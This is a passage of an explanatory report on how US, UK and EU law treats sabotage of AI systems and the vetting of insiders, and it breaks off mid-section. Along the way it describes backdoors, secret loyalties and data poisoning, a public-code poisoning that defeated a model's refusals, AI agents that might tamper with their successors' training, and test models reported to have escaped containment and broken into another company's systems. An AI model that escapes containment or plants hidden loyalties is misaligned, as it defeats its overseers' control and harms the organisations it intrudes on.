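# Laws against sabotaging or disabling AI systems, and vetting the people who have access to them

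## What counts as sabotaging or disabling an AI system?

Sabotage of an AI system means deliberately damaging, degrading or stopping the system, or the equipment and data it depends on, without the right to do so. Examples include burning down a data centre, deleting a model's files when leaving a job, and secretly adding corrupt text to a model's training data. Governments can respond in two broad ways. They can punish such acts as crimes, or they can control access through personnel vetting, which means checking people before they get access and again while they have it. How well either works depends on who the saboteur is and what they do.

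### The parts of an AI system

At the centre of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Around it stands everything that developers need to train the model and run it. An attacker can aim at any of these parts:

- Buildings and power: data centres house the computers, and substations and power lines feed them.
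- Chips: specialised processors do the arithmetic, both while a model trains and each time it answers.
- Training data: the model learns its behaviour from this material, which begins with an enormous general collection, much of it from the internet, and ends with smaller, mostly private sets that shape how the model responds to people.
- Model weights: these are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds the file can copy, alter or delete the model.
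- Code and instructions: software runs the training and filters the data, while a system prompt (text that a developer places ahead of the user's input) describes the job the finished model is to do.
- The running service: servers load the model, take requests from customers and return results.

Damaging one part of an AI system usually stops whatever depends on it. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud computing sites in the Gulf. According to Amazon's statement, reported by Fortune (2026), drones directly struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power. The facilities went offline, and Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments. The attackers did not need access to any model or code. The attack also shows how hard it is to say where an "AI system"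 ends, since banks depended on the same buildings as anyone running AI there.

Damage to a model, unlike damage to a building, may not be visible. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains why. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so security tools can flag a changed line. A model learns its behaviour from patterns in data, and corrupted examples can alter that behaviour without leaving an obvious trace in the finished model.

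### Five things a saboteur can do

The plainest form of sabotage is destroying an AI system's hardware or files. A burnt chip can't be recovered, but a deleted file may be, because developers routinely save snapshots of a model as it trains. The company may therefore lose very little if someone deletes the current weights, but it could lose the whole model if they delete the backups too.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish *model sabotage*, which makes a model less capable or less reliable, from *model subversion*, in which an attacker secretly makes the model serve the attacker's own ends. Sabotage might leave a model less intelligent or make it waste computing power, and ordinary performance tests have a fair chance of detecting it. Crude tampering with the model's weights is even easier to catch. Adding random noise to them causes a sudden jump in the model's error rate, which developers can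 spot by checking their training records. Banerjee and Aarne worry more that an attacker could swap the whole file for a poisoned version. To detect this, they suggest using a checksum, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

Subversion varies in severity. A model might lean towards one government's politics, which testers can discover by asking it enough political questions. It might contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to engage. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, where the model works towards the attacker's goals in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. The same technique may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty,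 depending on how capable the model is of planning and concealment. This makes it hard to set punishments, because two people could do the same thing to two models and cause a nuisance in one case and a national emergency in the other.

A saboteur can also disable safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add further restrictions in the system prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls deliberately getting around such restrictions "misuse enablement" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A user who gets past a refusal by rewording a request (a jailbreak) doesn't change the model, so the same restrictions still apply to other users. Someone who controls the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Of the two, only retraining clearly counts as "damaging or degrading" the model, since jailbreaking seems closer to breaking the rules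 of use.

Switching off an AI system may do no lasting damage, and responsible operators must be able to do it. Banerjee and Aarne count the ability to decommission a model that turns out to be compromised as a benefit of monitoring deployed models. An engineer stopping a dangerous model and an intruder stopping one that is working properly may press the same button, so if a shutdown is wrong, it is wrong only because the person had no right to carry it out.

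### Which interest each act harms

Information security specialists sort harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, known together as the CIA triad. The definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *information security* come from US statute. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to information.

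Switching off an AI system harms only its availability. Subverting it harms its integrity, and can do so while the service runs normally, so a law that required a crash or an outage would miss it. Degrading a model mainly harms integrity, though a model that is slowed enough is effectively unavailable. Destroying weights harms both integrity and availability, because the statutory definition of integrity covers destruction of information and users also lose access. Disabling safeguards fits the triad least well. NIST gives it a separate category for generative AI, and it threatens the owner's control over how people use the system and the safety of anyone the misuse would hurt.

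A single technique can also threaten more than one interest. According to NIST, an attacker can use data poisoning (placing corrupt material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves) to make a system unavailable or to violate its integrity. An offence defined by the technique would cover both results, whereas an offence defined by the protected interest would require proof of the poisoning's purpose or effect.

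Stealing a model's weights is a grave breach of confidentiality but not sabotage, because copying them leaves the original working as well as before. The owner loses exclusive control over something that represents billions of dollars of research, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including chip designs and training software, to benefit China. Theft can still be a step towards sabotage. NIST notes that attackers often extract a model to prepare stronger attacks, since knowing the weights makes weaknesses easier to find.

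Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is the neglected interest. Outages cost companies money, so market incentives protect availability, and weight theft has begun to receive attention. The point about availability seems right for ordinary outages, but it is less convincing for the Gulf, where drones hit Amazon's data centres despite the company's strong commercial reasons to keep them running.

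### Who might act

Some outsiders can tamper with an AI system without authorized access to it. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get past the model's safety restrictions. Outsiders may also use physical violence. Henrys's *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown* reports US prosecutors' allegations that a 20-year-old set fire to a gate at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and later tried to burn the company's headquarters. Officers said he carried documents about the danger AI poses to humanity. The case shows that hostility to AI can motivate violence, but an attack on a person's home is not an attack on an AI system, and even a fire at an office might leave every model running.

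An insider is a person whose job or contract gives them access to the system. Insiders might be recruits of a foreign intelligence service, or people with a grievance or a cause. The threat they pose is greatest for the private data used late in training, which outsiders mostly cannot reach. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives, who are also insiders, can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that ought to catch them. A chief executive could in principle have a secret loyalty built into a model, and the staff who did the work might believe they were following a legitimate order.

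Banerjee and Aarne judge states, which have the most money and skill, the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, with insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They base this ranking on motive, capability and precedents from other industries rather than on a count of attacks, and they concede that states were unlikely to try to degrade models at the level of AI capability when they wrote. They also list AI agents as possible attackers, since these might tamper with the training of their successors. A criminal court cannot try software, so the response in that case is to retrain, modify or remove the model, and any criminal liability has to fall on a human.

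The owner may do most of these things freely. A company can delete an old model, offer a weaker one or turn off its servers, although it may owe something to customers who relied on them. A system may also have several owners, since one firm can own the building and another the weights.

| Act | Outsider | Insider or executive | State | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Bombs a substation | Deletes weights and backups | Sends drones against a data centre | Deletes an obsolete model |
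| Degrading | Poisons public data so that a model learns badly | Plants faults in training code | Recruits an employee to slow a rival's training | Offers a cheaper, weaker version |
| Subverting | Plants a backdoor through public data | Builds in a secret loyalty | Backdoors a military system | Builds in a hidden bias towards its own products |
| Disabling safeguards | Plants text in public code that defeats refusals | Retrains the model to stop refusing | Steals the weights and strips the restrictions | Removes restrictions for a safety test |
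| Switching off | Breaks in and halts the service | Shuts down servers without permission | Cuts the power remotely | Stops a faulty model |

Most of these entries are hypothetical, but the drones, the text in public code and the substation are based on reported events. The substation is also a good example of what a prosecutor has to prove.

### The elements of a crime

KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) describes a 23-year-old accused of breaking into the grounds of an electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona, that serves data centres, and trying to install an explosive device on a breaker. He burned himself and called emergency services. The explosion and fire caused $150,000 in damage, and a grand jury indicted him on charges including arson, burglary, weapons misconduct and criminal damage. The case has not yet gone to trial.

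*Artificial Guilt*, a Just Security guide for US practitioners, explains that criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable mental state. Sabotage offences commonly also require a lack of authorisation and some kind of harm. In the Mesa case, the alleged act is entering the site and placing the device. The mental state would be that the man knew what he was doing and meant to cause damage. He lacked authorisation because the utility that owned the site had not let him in, and the harm is the repair bill.

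Changing one fact at a time shows how each element affects liability. If a utility engineer opens the same breaker for maintenance, the data centres may still lose power, but the engineer is authorised. If a lorry driver skids through the fence, there is harm but no guilty mind. If the police had stopped the man at the gate with the device in his bag, there would have been no damage, and prosecutors would have had to rely on attempt or possession of the explosive.

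Mental state has the most gradations of any element. Most ordinary US offences require that the accused acted *knowingly*, meaning they were aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if unaware of the law. Some require that the accused acted *wilfully*, meaning they also knew the act was unlawful. *Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a serious risk, such as running an untested script knowing that it could wipe the training data. An engineer who does this is not a saboteur under the definition used here, which requires a deliberate act, though a legislature could choose to punish such conduct too. People who help are harder to convict because they must have meant the crime to succeed. Someone who lends a colleague a password without that intent is not guilty of aiding the crime.

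None of the charges KJZZ lists in the Mesa case depends on AI. A jury can convict a man of arson without considering what the substation powered. If a legislature created a special offence of attacking AI systems, it would have to decide whether prosecutors must also prove that the attacker knew about the data centres. Requiring that proof would let some attackers escape the heavier charge, but without it the law would punish people for something about the target they did not know.

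### Threatening punishment or controlling access

Penalties prevent sabotage only if the would-be saboteur expects to be caught and cares about the consequences, and police and courts mostly act after the sabotage has happened. Vetting works earlier, by keeping untrustworthy people away from the weights or the training data, but it covers only people who need permission to get access. It would not have covered the man in Mesa or a stranger posting poisoned text on a public website. Criminal law applies to both people, but neither penalties nor vetting does much about a foreign drone crew.

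Gekker and colleagues treat deterrence and vetting as separate projects. To deter states, they propose declared consequences such as economic sanctions, which are a different tool from prison sentences. For laboratory staff, they propose background checks closer to those a government runs before granting a security clearance, which is formal permission to see classified material. The experts they consulted ranked the deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities and the background checks among the ten most cost-effective, but neither made both lists. These rankings are suggestive at best, because only 14 people scored the priorities in the workshop and several of the paper's contributors disclose commercial interests in AI security.

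Technical limits on access can support both vetting and prosecution. Gekker and colleagues want controls that stop even cleared staff from reaching material outside their role. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to a training dataset or any release of a new model, which restricts what a corrupt employee can do after passing every background check. A tamper-proof log of who approved what gives prosecutors a starting point for an investigation.

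## Which existing laws already make it a crime?

Prosecutors can use existing laws to charge someone who attacks an AI system. Model weights are data, the machines that run them are computers, and a data centre is a building. American, British and European laws forbid damaging all of these. The laws differ in what the offender must have intended, how much harm prosecutors must show and the maximum prison sentence. These differences determine which kinds of sabotage go unpunished or carry only light sentences.

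### Damage by computer in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law on computer crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*, it prohibits seven categories of conduct and covers more than hacking. For sabotage, the passage that matters in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* is paragraph (a)(5), which contains three offences of causing damage:

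- Under (A), a person knowingly sends a program, code or command and so intentionally causes damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer. The maximum is ten years in prison.
- Under (B), a person intentionally enters a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. The maximum is five years.
- Under (C), a person intentionally enters a protected computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss, even if they neither wanted nor foresaw it. The maximum is one year.

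These maximums are for first offences. A repeat offender faces up to 20 years under (A) or (B) and up to ten under (C).

The Act defines "damage" broadly, so that it covers harm to either the integrity or the availability of data, programs, systems and information. Altering a model's weights therefore counts, as does making the model unreachable. Reading the weights doesn't count, because that affects only their confidentiality. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one abroad if its use affects US commerce. An AI company's servers would almost certainly qualify.

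The ten-year and five-year maximums apply only if the offence caused at least one of six harms, or would have done so had an attempt succeeded:

- losses of at least $5,000 within a year
- actual or potential interference with someone's medical care
- physical injury
- a threat to public health or safety
- damage affecting a computer that the US government uses for justice, defence or national security
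- damage to ten or more protected computers within a year

The $5,000 loss is probably the easiest harm to prove. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating the attack and restoring the data, as well as revenue lost while the service was down, so the cost of hiring outside investigators could be enough to reach the threshold. If prosecutors can't prove any of the six harms, a first offence under (A) or (B) carries at most one year in prison, the same as (C). The maximum for the intentional offence rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, and to life if they knowingly or recklessly cause a death.

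Offence (A) requires prosecutors to show that the damage was unauthorised, but not that the access was, so they may be able to charge an employee who had a valid password, depending on how courts interpret authorisation. They must also show that the person transmitted something, such as a program or command. An intruder who smashes a rack of AI chips with a sledgehammer hasn't done that. Offences (B) and (C) fit him badly too, because hitting a computer doesn't obviously count as "accessing" it.

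The CFAA also forbids extortion. Someone who threatens by email to delete a company's model unless the company pays faces up to five years in prison, even if they never access the weights.

### Fire, explosives and national defence

Federal law punishes burning or bombing a data centre more severely than most computer crimes. Subsection (i) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 844* sets a prison sentence of five to 20 years for maliciously damaging property by fire or explosives, or trying to. The property must be used in interstate or foreign commerce or in an activity affecting it, as a commercial data centre plainly is. If someone is injured, the range becomes seven to 40 years, and if someone dies, the court can impose life imprisonment or the death penalty. Subsection (f) sets the same basic range for property that belongs to the US government or to an organisation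 that receives federal financial assistance, which could include a university's computing centre.

There is no minimum amount of damage. The offence carries a minimum sentence of five years, whereas a judge can impose a fine and no prison time for the CFAA's damage offences. Someone who starts a small fire in a server room therefore faces at least five years, while someone who wipes every model in the building over the internet might not go to prison at all. Subsection (h) widens the difference by adding ten years for anyone who uses fire or an explosive to commit a federal felony, to be served after the sentence for the felony itself.

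Federal law also has a chapter called "Sabotage", parts of which date from the First World War. Its main peacetime offence is in the U.S. Code's *Destruction of national-defense materials, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities* (2018). It covers anyone who wilfully injures, destroys, contaminates or infects such materials, premises or utilities, or tries to, with intent to obstruct US national defence. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies. Prosecutors don't have to show any financial loss, but they could struggle to prove that intent. A disgruntled engineer who wrecks a military supplier's servers to spite his manager may not intend to obstruct the national defence.

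It's also unclear whether an AI model counts as national-defence material. The definition in *18 U.S.C. § 2151* (2019) lists arms, livestock, forage and standing timber, then adds "all other articles of whatever description" suitable for use in national defence. A chip in a military data centre is clearly an article. A file of weights is more doubtful because everything else on the list is physical, though a court might read "of whatever description" literally. Attacks on the surroundings are simpler to prosecute because the definitions cover buildings where people produce or store defence material, the machinery inside, and the power lines that supply them.

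Two related offences could matter for military AI. Someone who deliberately makes defence material defective, intending to obstruct national defence, faces up to ten years in prison. An engineer who secretly trains a targeting model to fail with that intent would be an example, if the model counts as material. During a war or a declared national emergency, section 2153 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code raises the maximum sentence for destroying war material to 30 years. It also covers saboteurs who did not intend to obstruct the war or defence activities but had reason to believe that their act might.

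### British law: risk and foreign powers

Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to anyone who does something in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and who either intends to impair a computer or program or is reckless about doing so. The same applies to hindering access to data or making data less reliable, even temporarily. Prosecutors don't have to prove financial loss or that any impairment happened, because the offence consists of the act and the accused's state of mind. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

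Recklessness is therefore enough for the maximum ten-year sentence in Britain, twice the American maximum for reckless damage. But the accused must know that they lack permission, so an engineer who honestly but wrongly believes she has permission hasn't committed this offence, regardless of how much damage she causes.

Section 3ZA, added later, covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, in Britain or any other country. The person must know that the act is unauthorised and either intend the damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or life if the act causes, or creates a significant risk of, death, serious illness or injury, or serious damage to national security.

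Under the Act, damage to "human welfare" covers only death, illness, injury, and disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, to communications, to transport or to health services. Disabling a model that dispatches ambulances would probably qualify, but stopping a chatbot from answering students for a day probably would not. The saboteur's act doesn't have to be the main cause of the damage, or even a direct one. This helps prosecutors when an AI system is several steps removed from the harm, for example if a power company makes a bad decision because it relied on AI forecasts that someone had tampered with.

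The sabotage offence in section 12 of the UK Parliament's *National Security Act 2023* covers even more kinds of damage but fewer kinds of offender. An "asset" can be an electronic system or information as well as physical property. "Damage" includes alteration, contamination, interference, and any loss of access, function or reliability, whether permanent or temporary. Almost every attack on an AI system would count, including a backdoor that alters the model without slowing it down. The person must intend the damage or be reckless about it, and must act for a purpose that they know, or should realise from what they know, would harm Britain's safety or interests. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and both the saboteur and the asset can be anywhere in the world.

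The foreign-power condition narrows the UK offence. Prosecutors can meet it by showing that someone acted for or on behalf of a foreign power and knew, or ought to have known, that they were doing so. This includes acts that a government instigated, directed, paid for or agreed to, even through a chain of companies. Alternatively, prosecutors can show that the person intended to benefit a foreign power, without identifying which one. Governments, their agencies and most governing parties count as foreign powers. A rival AI company doesn't, unless a state is behind the attack, and neither does an anti-AI movement.

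In *Sabotage*, a factsheet on the bill that became the 2023 Act, the Home Office conceded that existing laws on criminal damage and computer misuse already covered similar activities. It said it wanted a new offence because Parliament hadn't written those laws with state-sponsored sabotage in mind, and none of them reflected the seriousness of acting for a foreign power. The factsheet lists data centres among the likely targets and deleting or corrupting data among the methods. It also describes a contractor at a nuclear company who follows a foreign power's instructions to skip safety procedures, so an omission can be sabotage too. The Home Office cited the test of prejudice to the United Kingdom as a safeguard for legitimate protest. Prosecutors also need the Attorney General's consent.

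### The European minimum

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/40/EU* (2013) sets out what EU member states' own criminal laws must contain. Member states had until September 2015 to comply, except Denmark, which opted out. Article 5 requires them to punish anyone who intentionally and without right deletes, damages, alters or suppresses computer data, or makes it inaccessible. Article 4 requires them to punish anyone who intentionally and without right uses such means to seriously hinder or interrupt an information system. Both articles apply "at least for cases which are not minor", and each country decides what is minor.

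The Directive sets a lower limit on each country's maximum sentence. For either offence, the maximum must be at least two years in prison, though a country may set it higher and judges may impose less. The maximum must be at least three years if the offender uses a tool designed for the purpose, such as malicious software, to affect a significant number of systems. It must be at least five years if the attack causes serious damage, targets a critical infrastructure system or is the work of a criminal organisation. Member states can decide what counts as "serious damage". The Directive's suggested examples are disruption of important public services, major financial cost and the loss of sensitive information.

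Whether an AI service is critical infrastructure depends on its role. The Directive describes critical infrastructure as essential to vital functions such as health, safety and economic well-being, and gives power plants, transport networks and government networks as examples. A model that helps run an electricity grid might qualify, but one that writes advertisements wouldn't, even if it cost far more to train.

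The Directive doesn't require countries to punish recklessness. It also excludes testers whom a company has hired to attack its own systems and people who don't know that their access is unauthorised. Companies can be liable, though, if a senior figure commits the offence for the company's benefit or if poor supervision lets a subordinate do so. If an AI developer's executives ordered an attack on a competitor's model, both the executives and the developer could therefore face penalties.

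These rules build on the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime (Convention)* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, which also deals with interference with data and systems. It defines a computer system as any device, or group of connected devices, that processes data automatically under a program, which easily includes the servers that run a model. The treaty reaches beyond Europe, and the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped negotiate it, according to the Council of Europe. To convict someone, a prosecutor still has to charge an offence under national law.

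### One deleted file under each law

Suppose a stranger uses a stolen password to enter a small AI company's cloud storage and deletes the only copy of its model's weights. He intends to delete the file, knows he has no permission, and touches nothing else. The table assumes that he has no previous convictions and that each country has jurisdiction.

| Law | Does it apply? | Maximum prison sentence |
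|---|---|---|
| US CFAA, intentional damage | Yes | 10 years if the loss reaches $5,000 or another listed harm occurs; otherwise 1 year |
| US arson and explosives law | No, because he used neither | None |
| US national-defence sabotage | Only if he meant to obstruct national defence and the weights count as defence material | 20 years |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Yes, whatever the loss | 10 years |
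| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3ZA | Only if he caused or risked serious damage of a listed kind, intentionally or recklessly | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| UK National Security Act, section 12 | Only if he met the foreign-power condition and had a purpose prejudicial to the UK | Life |
| National laws under the EU Directive | Yes, unless national law treats the case as minor | Set by each country: at least 2 years, or at least 5 for serious damage |

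The maximum sentence under the CFAA is ten years whether the weights cost $6,000 or $1 billion to produce, although a judge can take the loss into account below that limit. The loss might be hard to calculate. The statute counts the cost of restoring data to its previous condition, but a company that retrains a lost model is unlikely to end up with exactly the same weights. Defence lawyers could argue that the company has paid for a new model rather than restored the old one. This wouldn't help the intruder much in a criminal trial, where the cost of the investigation alone could exceed the $5,000 threshold, but it might matter a lot if the company sued the intruder for its losses, as the CFAA allows.

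If the company had a backup and restored the file in ten minutes at almost no cost, the maximum sentence under the US CFAA could fall to a year, and an EU country might dismiss the case as minor. In Britain the maximum would still be ten years, because the intruder did an unauthorised act intending to impair access to the data.

Suppose a hospital uses the model to schedule urgent operations. Interference with medical care is one of the CFAA's listed harms, so American prosecutors wouldn't need to prove $5,000 in losses. The maximum sentence would still be ten years unless the intruder knowingly or recklessly caused serious injury or death. British prosecutors could seek life imprisonment under section 3ZA if the deletion created a significant risk of serious injury and the intruder intended such injury or was reckless about causing it. An intruder who had no idea that a hospital used the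 model would have a good defence to that charge, but not to the ordinary charge under section 3.

If a foreign intelligence service paid him, the maximum British sentence could also rise to life in prison, even if nobody was in danger. The CFAA's damage offences don't raise the sentence for that reason, and the American sabotage law would apply only if he intended to harm national defence.

More than one country could prosecute the same deletion. If someone in Manchester attacked a server in Frankfurt owned by a company in Texas, Britain could prosecute because he acted there, Germany because the server was there, and the United States because the server affected American commerce.

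### Two physical attacks

Federal prosecutors have used the law on explosives against an alleged plot to bomb a data centre. In 2021 they charged Seth Aaron Pendley, a 28-year-old from Texas, with a malicious attempt to destroy a building with an explosive. HSToday's *Texas Militia Forum Member Charged* describes allegations that he planned to bomb a data centre in Virginia, believed its servers supported the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies, and hoped to knock out about 70% of the internet. A member of the public had reported his posts on a militia forum. An undercover FBI employee gave him fake explosives, and agents arrested him after he loaded them into his car.

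The charge carried up to 20 years even though the devices could never have exploded, because the offence includes attempts. Prosecutors might choose this charge over the sabotage law even when they could plausibly argue that the sabotage law applies. Both offences carry the same maximum unless someone is hurt, but the explosives offence has a five-year minimum and doesn't require proof that the bomber meant to obstruct national defence. As in the Mesa case, the charge didn't depend on what the target was powering or running.

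The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters led to federal and state charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at the home and said at the headquarters that he had come to kill anyone inside. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted damage and destruction of property by explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. They said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials.

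The state charges are more serious. The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to two counts of attempted murder and nine other charges, with possible sentences from 19 years to life. His lawyer called the attack "a property crime, at best" and said that he was in a mental health crisis. Prosecutors replied that Altman and a security guard were present and in danger. The judge granted a mental health evaluation and scheduled another hearing for later that month.

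The dispute is about the danger to people and has little to do with OpenAI's technology. If a jury accepted the defence's description, Moreno-Gama would still face the federal property charge and its five-year minimum. Federal prosecutors would have to connect the property to interstate commerce, which is presumably easier for OpenAI's headquarters than for a private house.

### Where the gaps appear to lie

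An outsider who deliberately breaks into an AI system and destroys it already commits a serious crime in all these jurisdictions. A new offence aimed at that person might increase the sentence or send a political message, but it would cover few people who can't already be prosecuted.

US federal law has a gap for physical attacks without fire or explosives. Flooding a private data centre or smashing its cooling pumps doesn't fit the CFAA's wording well, doesn't fall under the arson law, and is federal sabotage only if national defence is the target. Arizona's criminal damage charge against the man accused of attacking the Mesa substation suggests that state laws can fill this gap.

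Computer-crime laws depend heavily on a lack of authorisation, so they are harder to apply to people who have, or seem to have, permission. The lack of authorisation may be unclear when an employee has the right to delete files, or when a stranger posts poisoned text on a public website for developers to collect.

These laws are also hard to apply to damage that no human intended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that a company could be liable under the CFAA's recklessness offence if it disables a model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. They cite the 1991 *Morris* case, in which an appeals court upheld a man's conviction after his self-copying program spread through university,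 government and military computers without further direction from him.

This theory could be hard to prove. The CFAA offence covers reckless damage, but the entry itself must be intentional. OpenAI says it put the models in an environment cut off from the open internet except for one link. Morris's program, by contrast, was built to copy itself onto other machines. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They also advise companies on this kind of liability, so they have some reason to stress the risk.

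The White House has concentrated on attacks that use AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to illegally access or damage computers. The order gives no special priority to cases against people who damage AI systems without using AI.

The remaining gap is in the penalties. Damage to a computer that the US government uses for national security helps prosecutors reach the CFAA's ten-year maximum for intentional damage, but a first offender can't face more than that unless someone is seriously hurt or killed. An intruder who secretly corrupts a model that intelligence analysts rely on could therefore face the same maximum as one who costs a shop $5,000. If Congress thinks that is too lenient, it could raise the maximum for attacks on national-security computers without defining an AI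 system.

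## Can someone with authorised access be convicted?

A US jury can convict an employee who uses his own password to damage an AI system, provided prosecutors prove that he intended the damage and had no permission to cause it. Lack of permission is harder to prove against an insider than against a stranger who breaks in with no authorisation at all, because an engineer at an AI company may be authorised to open the model's weights, edit its training data and delete old files. Prosecutors have to show where that authorisation ended. Two American rulings on this problem seem at first to conflict, because a police officer who broke his department's rules won his appeal, while a computer administrator with unlimited access lost his.

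### Misusing information

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) began with an FBI sting on Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. A man working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to search the police licence-plate database. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, although he knew from his training that the department banned personal use of the database. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

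Prosecutors charged Van Buren under a separate clause, which forbids obtaining information by "exceeding authorised access" to a computer, and didn't accuse him of damaging anything. The statute defines this as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The government argued that Van Buren wasn't entitled to the record in those circumstances, because department policy prohibited personal searches. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, applying a "gates-up-or-down" test that asks whether the person had the right to reach that information through that computer. Under this test, an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X commits the offence if she takes a file from X, but not if she takes one from Y, however bad her reason.

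The Court based its decision on the statute's wording, but it also considered the consequences of the government's view. If breaking an employer's computer policy were enough, someone who read the news on a work laptop under such a policy would be a criminal. Guilt could also depend on how an employer worded its rules. One police department might forbid officers to use the database for private purposes, while another might forbid them to use information from it for private purposes. Only the first rule would limit access, so the same search could be a crime in the first department but not in the second.

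So a researcher at an AI company who is authorised to open the weights doesn't commit this particular offence by opening them out of spite, though she might commit a different one. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, was also an insider. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Those charges cover taking secrets, so they wouldn't fit an engineer who ruined a model and took nothing.

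Courts haven't settled what counts as a closed gate. A footnote in the ruling left open whether a contract or workplace policy can close one, or whether it takes a technical barrier such as a password. Project DisCo, a technology policy site, suggests that insiders could be subject to such written limits because employers can put them in the terms of employment. Until courts decide, an AI company that tells its interns to stay out of an unlocked folder of weights can't be sure that an intern who opens it has committed a crime.

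### Damaging a system without permission

In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a defendant with much wider access than Van Buren had. Michael Thomas ran IT operations at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company, and could open any data and change any setting on its network. After the company fired his friend, he spent a weekend sabotaging it. He deleted 625 files of backup history and disabled future backups. He also entered false contact details so that colleagues wouldn't receive automatic alerts, and changed a setting so that remote access would fail the next time someone restarted the system. Then he left a resignation letter. ClickMotive spent more than $130,000 repairing the damage.

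Prosecutors charged Thomas with the CFAA's intentional damage offence. His job required him to delete data and take systems offline, which counts as "damage" under the CFAA's broad definition. He argued that because his employer approved of this routine damage, nothing he did to the network while he worked there could be damage "without authorisation".

The judges were willing to assume that routine deletions count as damage, but they rejected the conclusion that permission to cause some damage covers all damage. A court has to decide whether the employee had permission for the particular act.

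ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, and prosecutors didn't offer the company's employee handbook as evidence. The court relied instead on the "expected norms of intended use", a phrase from one of its earlier cases. Deleting old files frees up storage and taking a server offline allows maintenance, so both benefit the owner in the long run. Thomas's changes did only harm, and he told the FBI that he had wanted to make the job harder for his replacement. His motive therefore helped to prove both that he lacked permission and that he intended the damage. The trial judge had sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in custody and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay $131,391.

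The two rulings are compatible because one concerns unauthorised access and the other unauthorised damage. Van Buren looked at a record without changing the database. Thomas was allowed to access all of ClickMotive's network, but he didn't have permission to damage it. The U.S. Supreme Court decided Van Buren's case four years after the Fifth Circuit decided Thomas's, and it didn't have to decide how the damage offence applies to employees. It did say that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files, which is the kind of harm Thomas caused.

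The Fifth Circuit's reasoning leaves out reckless insiders. The court pointed out that, of the CFAA's three damage offences, only intentional damage can apply to an insider, because the other two require unauthorised access. An engineer with a valid login who knowingly risks erasing the only copy of a model, while hoping that he won't, commits none of the three. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers recklessness, so it could still apply to him, but only if he knew that he had no permission for what he did.

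### The kill switch in Ohio

Courts outside the Fifth Circuit's three states don't have to follow *Thomas*, but prosecutors have used the same offence elsewhere since *Van Buren*. In March 2025 a jury in Ohio convicted Davis Lu, a software developer, of intentionally damaging protected computers. Prosecutors didn't name his employer, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton, a power management company.

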